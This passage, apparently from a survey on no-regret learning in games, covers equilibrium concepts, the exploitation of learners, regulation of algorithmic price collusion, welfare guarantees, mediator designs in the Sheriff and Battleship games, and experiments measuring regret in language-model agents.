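No-regret learners may now reach cooperation, but they need not. In another equilibrium, both players defect and then choose the big project whatever happened before, and each gets 5. There is also an equilibrium in which both defect and then choose the small project, and each gets 2. A learner will correctly learn to defect if its opponent's second move ignores the first round.

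Regret still leaves out reactions from one episode to the next. If an opponent remembers how the last two-round episode ended and retaliates in the next one, the learner has the same problem as with tit-for-tat. Longer episodes cover more reactions but make learning harder. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player has 349,525 information sets. A learner also gets only one episode from each ten-round relationship, and the theorems describe what happens over thousands of episodes.

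### Known endings and endless play

If both players know how many rounds a repeated prisoner's dilemma will last, adding rounds does not lead them to cooperate. Defecting in the last round gives each player a higher payoff, and nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both defect there whatever has happened before. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

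The same argument applies to EFCE and to every stricter notion. In the last round in which the mediator ever tells anyone to cooperate, a player who receives that recommendation can defect from then on. It gains at least 1 immediately, and in each later round it gets at least 1, which is what it would have got by obeying. The mediator can therefore never recommend cooperation to players who have obeyed so far.

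This argument does not apply to every coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose the game has three rounds, and the mediator draws a random first move for each player and tells the other player what it is, so that the move serves as a password. Both players then cooperate in rounds two and three, but a player who sees a wrong password or a later defection defects from then on. Players who follow this plan earn 2.25 + 3 + 3 = 8.25 on average. A player who commits in advance to ignoring the mediator must guess its own password, and can earn at most 7.5 on average. Players can therefore cooperate here and still have low external regret over whole strategies. Counterfactual regret minimisation rules out this outcome because it also compares actions at each last-round information set, where defecting always gives a higher payoff.

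Cooperation can survive in the two-round game with joint projects because the second round has two equilibria, so the players can reward first-round cooperation by playing the better one. Liu and colleagues note that if the game played in each round has only one equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect outcome over a known, finite number of rounds is to play that equilibrium every time. They also cite work from the 1980s showing that limits on the players' memory can restore near-cooperative equilibria in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

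The result is different when the game has no fixed last round and another round follows each one with probability δ. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation then has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − δ), while defecting gives 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

*Folk theorems* generalise this. If the players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs they can jointly produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so equilibrium payoffs include 3 each and lopsided deals such as 4 for one player and 1.5 for the other. Permanent defection is also still an equilibrium. Folk theorems do not show that learners will find the outcomes that threats can sustain.

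### Exploiting a learner

An opponent who knows how a learner adapts can plan its moves many episodes ahead. The usual benchmark for such an opponent is its *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn in a single episode by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the learner choose its best reply.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any learner with vanishing external regret, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative). It only has to keep playing a strategy close to the one it would have committed to. Against many common learners it can do better still. In their example, with one small payoff set to 0.1, the exploiter chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

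| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter's Stackelberg value is 0. The exploiter earns 2 only when it plays bottom and the learner plays right, but if it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle.

Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, roughly as exponential weights does. The exploiter plays top for the first 500 of 1,000 episodes and bottom for the rest.

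| Episodes | Exploiter plays | Learner plays | Exploiter earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | top | left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | bottom | left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | bottom | right | 900 | 0 |

By episode 500, always playing middle would have lost the learner 500. Middle would then have gained 1 per episode, but its total catches up with right's only at the end. So the learner keeps playing right, and the exploiter averages 0.9 per episode. The learner has no external regret, since it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. But playing middle in the 450 episodes in which it played right would have earned 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 per episode.

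A learner with vanishing swap regret cannot be exploited in this way. For each action the learner takes, low swap regret means that the action was close to a best reply to the exploiter's average play in the episodes where the learner took it. The exploiter could have committed to that average, so it earns at most about its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show that low external regret gives the same protection in constant-sum games and when the learner has only two actions.

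This protection can weaken when the learner's actions have similar payoffs. Hartline gives an example in which the learner has two actions whose payoffs differ by at most ε, and a swap regret of r lets the exploiter's extra payoff reach r/ε. If ε is 0.01, a regret of just 0.005 could give the exploiter an extra 0.5 per episode. Swap regret must therefore be small compared with the payoff differences that matter to the learner.

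An opponent who obtains its Stackelberg value can also leave the learner with a very bad outcome. In Chicken, a driver who always dares gets this value, 7, while any no-regret learner learns to yield and earns 2. Learners with low swap regret may even be easier to exploit, because an opponent can need fewer episodes to discover which strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of actions against any learner with low swap regret, but exponential against some learners with only low external regret.

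An opponent who faces several learners has less control. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the opponent earns less than its Stackelberg value. The opponent can guarantee only what it would get if the learners answered its commitment with a correlated equilibrium.

In game trees, low swap regret over complete strategies still protects a learner from manipulation, but it can take exponentially many episodes to achieve. The efficient alternatives known before 2025, such as low trigger regret or low regret against linear deviations, came with no comparable protection. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduced *profile swap regret* for games whose strategy sets are polytopes, including game trees. They prove that a learner is safe from manipulation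 if and only if its profile swap regret vanishes, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that efficient algorithms achieve this. For an agent that bargains repeatedly with strategic opponents, this guarantee is probably more useful than convergence to an EFCE. However, the outcomes that learners with low profile swap regret can reach differ from those that a mediator can implement, whereas in one-shot games low swap regret and mediation lead to the same outcomes.

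### Pricing algorithms

Many firms already let algorithms set their prices, and these algorithms react to one another. Economists worry about *algorithmic collusion*, in which such algorithms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between the firms. Hartline describes a 2020 simulation in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. Algorithms that could see the previous round's prices learned to keep prices high through a pattern like tit-for-tat, without being programmed to. In other simulations, algorithms with no memory of past prices also reached high prices, because they wrongly treated their rivals' behaviour as fixed random noise.

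Requiring low external regret would not be enough to prevent this. Suppose two sellers with no costs post whole-number prices from 1 to 10. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and they split it if their prices are equal. Competition should push the price down to 1 or 2, since at any higher shared price each seller gains by undercutting the other by 1. But suppose both post 10, then 4, then 4 again, and keep repeating this cycle. Each earns 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 per cycle. The best fixed prices a seller could have posted against the other's cycle are 3, which would win all three sales, and 9, which would win one, and either would also earn 9. Neither seller therefore has any external regret, even though the average price is 6.

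The scheme does produce swap regret, because a seller would gain 4 per cycle by posting 9 whenever it posted 10, and 2 more by posting 3 whenever it posted 4. No correlated equilibrium of this market includes a price above 2. If the highest price the mediator ever recommends were 3 or more, a seller told to post it could make a sale only by tying with the other seller. If they sometimes tied, the seller would do better to undercut by 1. If they never tied, it would earn nothing and would do better to post 1.

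A seller can also exploit a rival learner that has only low external regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a 2025 result that a seller with a simple, unchanging pricing strategy can lead such a learner to prices above the Nash level without threats.

For these reasons, Hartline and co-authors have proposed since 2024 that regulators require low swap regret. Any seller can meet this standard on its own by using a suitable algorithm. A regulator can check it from sales data without reading the source code, and sellers may still use any private information they have about demand. The test works because it leaves out retaliation. Suppose both sellers always post 6 and each earns 3. Against the same recorded prices, a seller that undercut to 5 would have earned 5. Each seller's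 regret is therefore 2, even if fear of a price war is what keeps both prices at 6.

One objection is that the test does not detect collusion as such. It also fails sellers who set a foolish price by mistake or who price high only because a rival would punish a price cut. Hartline accepts that the test fails sellers who make mistakes, and argues that competitive behaviour is easier to define than collusion.

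The test may also need a lot of data. Distinguishing a regret of r from one of 2r takes on the order of (k·p / (α·r))² · ln(k/δ) rounds, where k is the number of price levels, p the highest price, α the minimum probability with which the seller tries each price, and δ the chance of error. With ten price levels, each tried at least 1 per cent of the time, a target regret of a tenth of the highest price and a 5 per cent chance of error, this is about 530 million rounds, ignoring the constant factor. A 2025 version relaxes some of the assumptions behind this bound.

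More seriously, regulators rarely know a seller's costs, so the test assumes whatever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. Two sellers who always post 6 look perfectly competitive if each unit costs them 4, since each then earns 1 and would also earn 1 by undercutting to 5. Hartline reports a simulation in which Q-learning algorithms passed the test in this way.

Lawmakers have instead mostly restricted the information that pricing algorithms use or exchange. Hartline and colleagues argue that a blanket ban of this kind is incompatible with good learning. They call a correlated equilibrium *information-value-free* if each player could earn just as much from some fixed action. The mediated equilibrium in Chicken that gives each driver 5 does not meet this condition, because the best fixed action earns only 4.67. The mediator's recommendations are therefore worth 0.33 to each driver.

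A learner meets both requirements if it has no swap regret and also does no better than the best fixed action. Hartline and colleagues show that the two can conflict. Suppose a learner has three actions, which pay ½, −1 and 0 in each of the first 500 episodes and −1, 1 and 0 in each of the next 500. To avoid swap regret whatever happens next, it must play the first action throughout the first half, which earns 250. It can continue with that action for at most 250 more episodes before its total from the action becomes negative, which would give it swap regret for not having played the third action instead. It must then play the second action for at least 250 episodes. Its total is at least 250, whereas no fixed action earns more than 0, so it fails the second requirement because the timing of its switch contains valuable information.

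Their main theorem extends this to games between two learners. If one has no swap regret and the other adjusts gradually, as most standard algorithms do, the learners' record of play in some games stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium. A central planner could easily compute such an equilibrium in a small game. But *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, September 2026) proves that with many players, even a rough approximation is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium and can require exponentially many payoff queries.

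These results are evidence against banning every informative pattern of prices. They are much weaker evidence against narrower rules, such as the US Department of Justice's position that firms should not set prices using competitors' confidential data. The learner in the proof receives no such data and reacts only to its own payoffs.

Anagnostides and Zheng also describe an alternative to the swap-regret standard. Exponential weights and related algorithms keep external regret close to zero without letting it fall far below, so they generate almost no valuable information. They also stop using dominated actions, and the paper cites 2026 work by Nisan and Zerah, who argue that algorithms with this property reach competitive prices when two sellers undercut each other. In the market above, such an algorithm would first stop charging 10, because 9 never earns less and sometimes earns more. It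 would then stop charging 9, and so on down. The two regret conditions alone would not ensure this, because the cycle of 10, 4 and 4 has an external regret of exactly zero and so satisfies both.

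## Which equilibrium the agents reach and how good it is

The convergence theorems guarantee that the record of play approaches a set of equilibria, but they don't determine which member of the set. In Chicken, the best mediator gets the two drivers a total payoff of 10.5. A worse mediator could make them crash in one episode in five and have exactly one driver yield in the rest, each driver equally often. A driver told to yield knows that the other will dare, and so gets 2 by yielding and 0 by daring. A driver told to dare faces one who yields two times in three, and expects 14/3 from either action. Neither driver can gain by disobeying, so this is also a correlated equilibrium, but the total payoff is only 7.2. Other equilibria are unequal, such as the one in which the same driver always yields and gets 2 while the other gets 7.

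Low regret makes play stable, but the stable outcome can still be wasteful or unfair. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "selection gap" in *Phi-Actor-Critic*.

### A lower limit on total payoffs

In some games, even the worst outcome of no-regret learning is reasonably good. The usual measure of an outcome is *welfare*, the players' total payoff. This total excludes everyone outside the game, so two sellers who keep prices high have high welfare at their customers' expense.

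In *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Tim Roughgarden recounts that many early proofs about welfare in routing, scheduling and auctions followed the same template. Roughgarden's theory of *smooth games* makes that template precise. Let W(s) be welfare under the joint strategy s, and OPT the highest welfare possible. As *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems* (2021) states the condition, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if some joint strategy s* satisfies, for every s,

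Σ u(player's part of s*, the others' parts of s) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W(s), summing over the players.

The left side adds up what each player would get by switching alone to its part of s*. In a record of play, each player's average payoff is at least what that switch would have earned, minus its average external regret. Adding this up over the players and rearranging gives

average welfare ≥ (λ · OPT − total average regret) / (1 + μ).

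Once regret has vanished, average welfare is therefore at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. The argument works for any μ above −1.

For Chicken, let s* be "both yield", which gives the optimum of 12. With λ = 1/3 and μ = −4/9, the right side of the condition is 4 + (4/9) · W(s).

| Joint action | Welfare | Sum if each driver switched alone to yielding | Sum the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
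| Both yield | 12 | 12 | 9.33 |
| One yields | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Both dare | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The condition holds in every row, so drivers without external regret have an average combined payoff of at least 4/(5/9) = 7.2, or 60 per cent of the optimum. No better guarantee is possible, because the mediator that makes them crash one time in five gives them exactly 7.2.

*Learning in Games* (2016) lists how far outcomes can fall short of the optimum in several larger families of games. If delays on a road network grow linearly with traffic, the total delay for no-regret drivers is at most 2.5 times what it would be under the best plan. In a first-price auction, welfare is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the optimum.

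Bargaining games can lack any such guarantee. Suppose two agents divide 10 by naming demands at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. If both always demand all 10, neither could have earned anything by changing its own demand. They therefore have no external regret and no swap regret, even though their welfare is zero.

Private information complicates the guarantee further. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) studies games in which each player learns its own *type*, such as how much it values a good, and then acts once. The players minimise *untruthful swap regret*, which measures what a player could have gained by acting as if it had another type, by replacing the actions its strategy chose, or both. Their record of play approaches a *communication equilibrium*, in which players report their types to a mediator and then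 receive recommendations, and nobody gains by lying or disobeying. Most known smoothness guarantees for such games also hold for the equilibria these learners reach.

The welfare result assumes that types are independent and that a player's payoff depends only on its own type, so it does not cover the negotiation over the used machine, where the buyer's payoff depends on something only the seller knows.

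### Bribing the sheriff

The Sheriff game, from *Power of Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019), is a small negotiation with several moves. A smuggler secretly chooses how many illegal items to load, each worth 5. In each bargaining round the smuggler offers a bribe and the sheriff says yes or no, but only the last round counts. If the sheriff says yes in that round, it keeps the bribe and lets the cargo through. If it says no, it inspects the cargo, and the smuggler pays a fine of 1 per illegal item. If there are none, the sheriff pays the smuggler 1.

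Farina and colleagues computed the EFCE with the highest welfare, using the definition in which advice stops after a deviation. The table gives the payoffs when bribes can be up to 2, with the smuggler's payoff listed first.

| Most items the smuggler can load | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 2.28, 1.26 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 10 | 1.76, 0.93 | 7.26, 1.82 | 8, 2 |
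| 20 | 1.59, 0.77 | 6.65, 1.66 | 8, 2 |

The size of the bribe limits what the two players can achieve. A sheriff who expects two items can get 2 by inspecting, so a bribe of 2 is enough to get two items through but not three. With only one round, a larger hold leaves both players worse off, because the sheriff has to allow for the possibility that the smuggler will be tempted to overload it.

Extra rounds help even though the early bribes have no direct effect on payoffs, because they can carry a password. A simplified version of the scheme that Farina and colleagues describe works as follows:

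1. The mediator recommends loading two items.
2. Once the smuggler has done so, the mediator recommends a randomly chosen opening bribe of 0, 1 or 2, which is the password.
3. The smuggler offers 2 in the last round, and the sheriff accepts only if the opening bribe matched the password.

A smuggler who loads ten items instead gets no more advice and has to guess the password. A correct guess pays 50 − 2 = 48, and a wrong one costs 10. With three possible passwords, overloading pays (48 − 20)/3 = 9.33 on average, which is more than the 8 from obeying, so the scheme fails. With three rounds there are nine possible passwords, and overloading loses 3.56 on average, so a smuggler with room for ten items needs a third round before the payoffs reach 8 and 2.

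The password works only if the smuggler sees it after loading. In an NFCE the smuggler reads its whole plan before loading, so it could overload and still give the right password. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm (2022) found that with ten items and two rounds, every NFCE gives the players a total of 0.82, whereas the best EFCE gives 9.08. Letting all ten items through would give 50, so no smoothness argument can guarantee more than 1.6 per cent of the optimum here.

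Learners that eliminate swap regret over complete plans therefore end up with less than a tenth of the welfare of the best EFCE. Learners that only eliminate trigger regret could do better, but nothing in their learning rule leads them to the best EFCE, and the outcome with welfare 0.82 is also an EFCE. An equilibrium with higher welfare may not be desirable, since higher welfare in this game means that more contraband gets through.

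### Deliberate misses in Battleship

In the second game of Farina and colleagues, two players each hide one ship on a board of three cells and take turns shooting, with two shots each. A player gains 1 for sinking the other's ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk, so every sinking lowers welfare by 1. In the best Nash equilibrium, both players hide and shoot at random, both ships survive one time in nine, and expected welfare is −8/9. In the best EFCE, both ships survive five times in eighteen, and expected welfare is −13/18.

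The mediator achieves this by recommending mostly deliberate misses. Player 1's recommended first shot hits with probability only 2/27, so each of the other two cells hides the ship with probability 25/54. If player 1 shoots at one of those instead and misses, the mediator then tells player 2 to shoot at the cell with player 1's ship. Deviating therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of 25/54 − 2 · 29/54, or about −0.61, compared with −0.11 for obeying.

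The mediator does not react to the deviation, because player 2's plan already includes a reply to every shot that player 1 might take.

### What a forgiving mediator can still threaten

In Battleship, the punishment comes from the opponent's next shot, so continuing to give advice does not weaken the threat. In the Sheriff game, the threat is that the smuggler will not learn the password, so whether it remains depends on which advice continues.

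In Hugh Zhang's forgiving equilibrium, a player sees only the recommendation for the information set it has reached. The mediator can therefore prepare separate advice for a smuggler who loaded ten items. For example, it can say "open with 0" whatever the password is. This smuggler has heard only "load two", so every password is equally likely and 0 is as good a guess as any. The advice is the best possible given what the smuggler knows, as the forgiving condition requires, but it reveals nothing about the password.

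The threat therefore remains intact. The same method works for any EFCE, because after a deviation the mediator can base its advice only on what the player has already heard. A forgiving mediator can thus reproduce the outcome of every EFCE, even though many EFCEs are not forgiving.

The threat disappears under the version of continuing advice that Forges and Ray describe, where a player sees the recommendation for every position it might be in at that stage. An overloaded smuggler would then also see the password meant for a smuggler with two items. Announcing the password publicly would have the same effect.

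Someone must therefore make sure the password reaches only a smuggler who has loaded two items. If the mediator cannot check the cargo and has to ask, the smuggler can lie.

### The cost of finding the best equilibrium

A designer who wants the best equilibrium must first find it. The *threshold problem* is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with welfare above a given number. A linear program solves it for one-shot games and for the EFCEs of two-player game trees without chance moves, which is how Farina and colleagues could handle Sheriff and Battleship.

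Chance moves or a third player make the problem much harder. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that for EFCE, agent-form equilibrium and their coarse versions, the problem is then *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For agent-form equilibrium, this holds even with two players and no chance moves.

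The problem is harder for NFCE. Cheval and colleagues show that it is *PSPACE-hard* in games with many players and chance moves, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In their construction, one player sets each of n variables to true or false. Player i may have to repeat the values of all the earlier variables and may have to decide whether to bet on variable i. Welfare is highest if every player repeats the values correctly and declines the bet.

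In an NFCE, player i knows the earlier values before it moves, and it will decline the bet only if variable i is still equally likely to be true or false given those values. The best equilibrium must therefore mix all 2^n assignments equally, and with 30 variables there are over a billion. But a designer who accepts any NFCE can always use one that mixes few joint strategies.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheval and colleagues claimed that the PSPACE result also held for games without chance moves, but they withdrew that claim. They report in their November 2026 paper that Horn has since proved the problem *EXPTIME-hard* for games with chance moves, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-hard problem, whereas NP-hardness rules one out only if P and NP differ.

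### Mediators that also listen

Giving the mediator more power can make the best equilibrium easier to compute. Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm let players send messages to the mediator, which remembers them and can use them when advising other players. Finding the best equilibrium then takes only polynomial time.

One approach treats the mediator as an extra player in the game tree. If the mediator has a perfect memory, it has a compact sequence form, so a linear program can choose its strategy. An EFCE corresponds to a mediator that, while advising one player, forgets everything it has learned from the others. The sequence form doesn't work for a mediator that forgets, and choosing its strategy becomes NP-hard.

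Whether messages raise welfare depends on whether players can lie. The table lists the highest welfare in four of the test games. In the ridesharing game, drivers choose which customers to serve.

| Game | Best EFCE | Mediator remembers, players can stay silent but not lie | Mediator remembers, players can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, ten items, two rounds | 9.08 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Sheriff, ten items, three rounds | 10 | 10 | 0.82 |
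| Small Battleship game | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.75 |
| Ridesharing | 10.79 | 11.49 | 11.46 |

In ridesharing, the mediator can pass useful information from one driver to another, and lying does little harm. In the Sheriff game, a smuggler who can lie about the cargo makes the password useless. A marketplace running such a scheme for AI agents would therefore need logs or inspections to verify what the agents report, as well as a private channel to each agent.

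A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow in practice. In a three-round Sheriff game with bribes of up to 3, finding the best EFCE took 2.5 seconds, while finding the best equilibrium when players could lie took 17 minutes.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

A mediator with money can move learners from a bad equilibrium to a good one. In the earlier choice between a big and a small joint project, both players get 4 if they choose the big one together, 1 if they choose the small one together, and 0 if their choices differ. If they are stuck on the small project, the mediator can promise to pay 2 to any player who chooses the big project while the other chooses the small one. Choosing big then gives a player at least 1 more than choosing small, whatever the other player does.

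Players with average regret below ε therefore each choose the small project in at most a fraction ε of the episodes. The mediator pays only when their choices differ, so it spends at most 4ε per episode on average, or 0.04 when ε = 0.01. This average payment goes to zero as the players' regret does.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies how to use payments to lead players in game trees to a chosen equilibrium, with the average payment shrinking to zero. The paper also proves that no fixed total budget is enough. In its example, a learner whose total regret over T rounds grows like √T can keep making occasional mistakes, and the total payments can then grow at the same rate.

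The mediator in the example must know the payoffs, see the players' choices and have enough money for its promises to be credible. The players only need to keep their regret low when the payments are counted in their payoffs. If the target is not an equilibrium, the mediator must keep paying indefinitely. To keep two players cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to pay each of them 2 in every episode, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3.

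### Designing the game around the goal

A designer who can write the rules of the game may be able to remove the bad equilibria. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, construct rules under which every correlated equilibrium produces the outcome the designer wants. Players without internal regret then reach that outcome whichever equilibrium they approach.

This is possible exactly when the designer's goal satisfies a condition called *Maskin monotonicity*. If the goal requires different outcomes in two states of the world, some agent's preferences must differ between those states in a way that can expose a false report. Suppose a designer wants a sale at a price of 6 if the buyer values the good at 10, and no sale if the buyer values it at 4. If the agents report 10 when the true value is 4, the designer can expose the false report by offering the buyer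 "no sale", which the buyer would accept but a buyer who valued the good at 10 would refuse.

The rules require every agent to report the state. Another agent can challenge a report, and the challenge replaces the planned outcome with a test outcome that the challenger prefers only if the report was false. An agent whose report is successfully challenged pays a fine larger than anything it could gain by lying. In equilibrium nobody makes a false report that leads to the wrong outcome, so nobody pays a fine.

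The designer does not need to know the state, but must be able to impose outcomes and collect fines. The theorem assumes that all the agents know the state. Agents that learn by a regret rule can need less information, because the rule uses only their own payoffs. In a simulated trade between a buyer and a seller, agents using such a rule reached the intended outcomes without knowing each other's preferences. But the state must stay the same while they learn, so the result does not cover the haggle, where chance decides in each episode whether the machine is sound. Agents may also pay heavy fines for mistakes they make while learning.

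### Training for welfare and low regret together

A single developer who trains all the agents can include welfare in the training objective. Lee and colleagues' Phi-Actor-Critic method maximises the agents' total estimated return while trying to keep each agent's estimated swap regret below a limit. The penalty on an agent's regret rises when that regret exceeds the limit.

The estimates come from a *critic*, a neural network that sees the overall state and all the agents' actions during training, while the agents act on local observations. The developer therefore needs access to the overall state and control over every agent's training, and also decides whose payoffs count. Competing companies are unlikely to give one another that much control.

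The experiments confirm that low regret does not guarantee high welfare. In a task where agents had to spread out over several landmarks, an older method called COMA had about a tenth of Phi-Actor-Critic's regret, but its average reward was −91, compared with −42 for Phi-Actor-Critic. In Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave others nearby unpicked, Phi-Actor-Critic earned a total reward of 134. The better of the two rival methods earned 117 but divided it more equally among the agents. Both sets of results are averages over five training runs.

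Whether Phi-Actor-Critic stays within the set of correlated equilibria is less clear. The same critic guides the training and supplies the regret estimates used to evaluate the result, so an error in the critic could hide a profitable deviation. Lee and colleagues also report that their agents learned to cooperate in a 25-round prisoner's dilemma. No EFCE includes cooperation if the agents can tell which round is the last. In that case, the agents earned more by leaving the set of equilibria rather than by reaching a better one within it, and they would lose those gains if their owners later let them adapt selfishly.

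## Regret and equilibrium play measured in language-model agents

A language model can learn from earlier episodes by being retrained, which changes its weights, or by adapting *in context*, which means using a record of those episodes in its prompt while its weights stay the same. An agent whose weights are fixed after deployment can keep its regret low only by adapting in context, and several experiments test whether language models do this.

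### Measuring regret from a model's choices

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. In each episode, the prompt listed the loss each of two actions would have incurred in every earlier episode, and the model replied with a probability for each action. The researchers told the model to use this history but not how, and they did not ask it to minimise regret. Some losses were random, and others followed a straight line or a wave.

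The models also played one another in repeated versions of six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and of 100 random games with three or four players. They never saw the payoff tables, but after each episode, each model learned what each of its actions would have earned on average against the strategies the others had just chosen. That is all the feedback an external-regret rule needs.

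In most of these tests, regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. In most of the games, it was also lower than the regret of standard learning algorithms. GPT-4o did less well in runs of 500 episodes, where the prompt gave only the total loss of each action. With uniformly random losses, its total regret grew roughly as T^0.85, compared with T^0.6 for exponential weights. At those rates, GPT-4o would have to play about a hundred times as many episodes to halve its average regret, compared with about six times as many for exponential weights.

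The statistical tests cannot show that average regret approaches zero. One checks whether average regret falls from one episode to the next more than half the time, and the other checks whether the growth exponent of total regret is below 1. A player whose total regret after T episodes is T + 10√T would pass both tests, but its average regret would never fall below 1.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed even these tests on two simple loss sequences. In one, the lower loss alternates between the two actions, with some noise. A player that always chooses the action with the lower loss in the previous episode soon loses between 9 and 10 in every episode. Without the noise, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and did well. In the other sequence, an adversary sees the model's probabilities and assigns a loss of 10 to the action the model favours and 0 to the other. The better fixed action then has an average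 loss of at most 5 per episode, so a model that always puts 90 per cent probability on its favourite has a regret of at least 4 per episode. Only a model that mixes the two actions almost evenly can avoid such high regret.

Park, Liu and colleagues also suggest why learning to predict text might produce low regret. Suppose the training text contains noisy records of how well some options did, each followed by the choice of someone who knew the options' true worth. A model that learns to predict those choices will in effect add up those records, add random noise, and pick the option that looks best. This is a known no-regret rule called follow-the-perturbed-leader. A version of it fitted to GPT-4's choices predicted them well where regret was low, but not in the two failure cases.

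In the six two-player games, each player has only two actions, so low external regret also implies low internal regret, and the record of play is close to a correlated equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

### What the record in the prompt contains

A regret-minimising algorithm always uses the same information in the same way, but a language model's behaviour depends on how the prompt presents past play. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested eight ways of presenting this history to 18 agents that chose routes through a small road network for 40 episodes. Agents came closer to equilibrium and changed routes less often when they saw a summary instead of the full transcript, their regret instead of their payoff, and only their own past choices.

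Giving a model a summary of past losses does not always help. Park, Liu and colleagues tested a sequence in which the losses first alternate between actions, and then the same action has a high loss every time. GPT-4 did very well when it saw the full record, but when it saw only the totals, its regret was much higher than that of the standard algorithms. Totals don't show that the pattern has changed, which matters less in a route game where the other drivers settle on their routes.

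Reaching equilibrium was also not always good for the drivers. The network shows *Braess's paradox*, in which an extra road makes everyone's trip longer in equilibrium, so the agents would do better if they all ignored that road.

In some experiments, the models do not seem to learn. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) studied GPT-4o in repeated sealed-bid auctions. In first-price auctions, the average scaled gap between the actual and the best bid was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. In second-price auctions it rose from 0.1282 to 0.1447, a difference that could easily be chance. The gaps show no sign of the improvement that the welfare guarantee for first-price auctions assumes, though they are not regrets.

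A more recent benchmark, *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), compares language-model agents in auctions with two standard algorithms that choose from the same actions, and changes the buyers' preferences partway through. Some agents bid at cost, which left them no profit, some gave up, and some barely revised their bids after the change. Because the change alters the game, the best single action for the whole run is a poor standard for judging the agents.

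The growing record of past episodes limits how long these tests can practically run. In the tests of Park, Liu and colleagues, every new episode required sending the whole history again, so the total amount of text sent grew with the square of the run's length. The bounds for learning rules often require thousands of episodes or more. Newer models can read much longer prompts, but they may not use such a long record well.

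Most direct measurements of regret concern models that are now old. In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar wrote in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* that off-the-shelf models still struggle with basic repeated decisions, but the studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025. A current agent that can write and run code could run exponential weights, and the external-regret theorem would apply to the agent as long as it followed the algorithm's output.

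### Training models to have less regret

Developers can also train a model to minimise regret directly. Park, Liu and colleagues proposed a *regret-loss*, under which a network trains on many random loss sequences and its weights are adjusted to lower its regret, with extra emphasis on the sequences where regret is highest. This method doesn't require labels for the correct actions. The small networks they trained this way handled both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed, although GPT-4 still had less regret in repeated games.

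Regret-loss needs numerical outputs, but language models write text. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models to imitate their own best runs. The model works through the same written scenario several times and is then trained on the text of the runs with the lowest regret, including its reasoning. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

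Low regret in one run may be luck, so imitating such runs may not teach a model to learn. In an idealised version of this training, the model is trained to predict the choice that turned out best in each sequence. That choice isn't known until the sequence ends, so the model's best prediction depends on each choice's total so far. Park, Chen and colleagues prove that a very simple network trained this way ends up running a standard no-regret algorithm.

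Gemma-2-9B was trained on runs of 25 episodes with three actions and tested on runs of 50 episodes. The payoffs of all actions were visible after each episode. The table shows the total regret at the end, over 50 runs.

| Type of reward | Average: before training | Average: after training | Average: no-regret algorithm | Worst run: before training | Worst run: after training | Worst run: no-regret algorithm |
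|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 | 137 | 93 | 50 |
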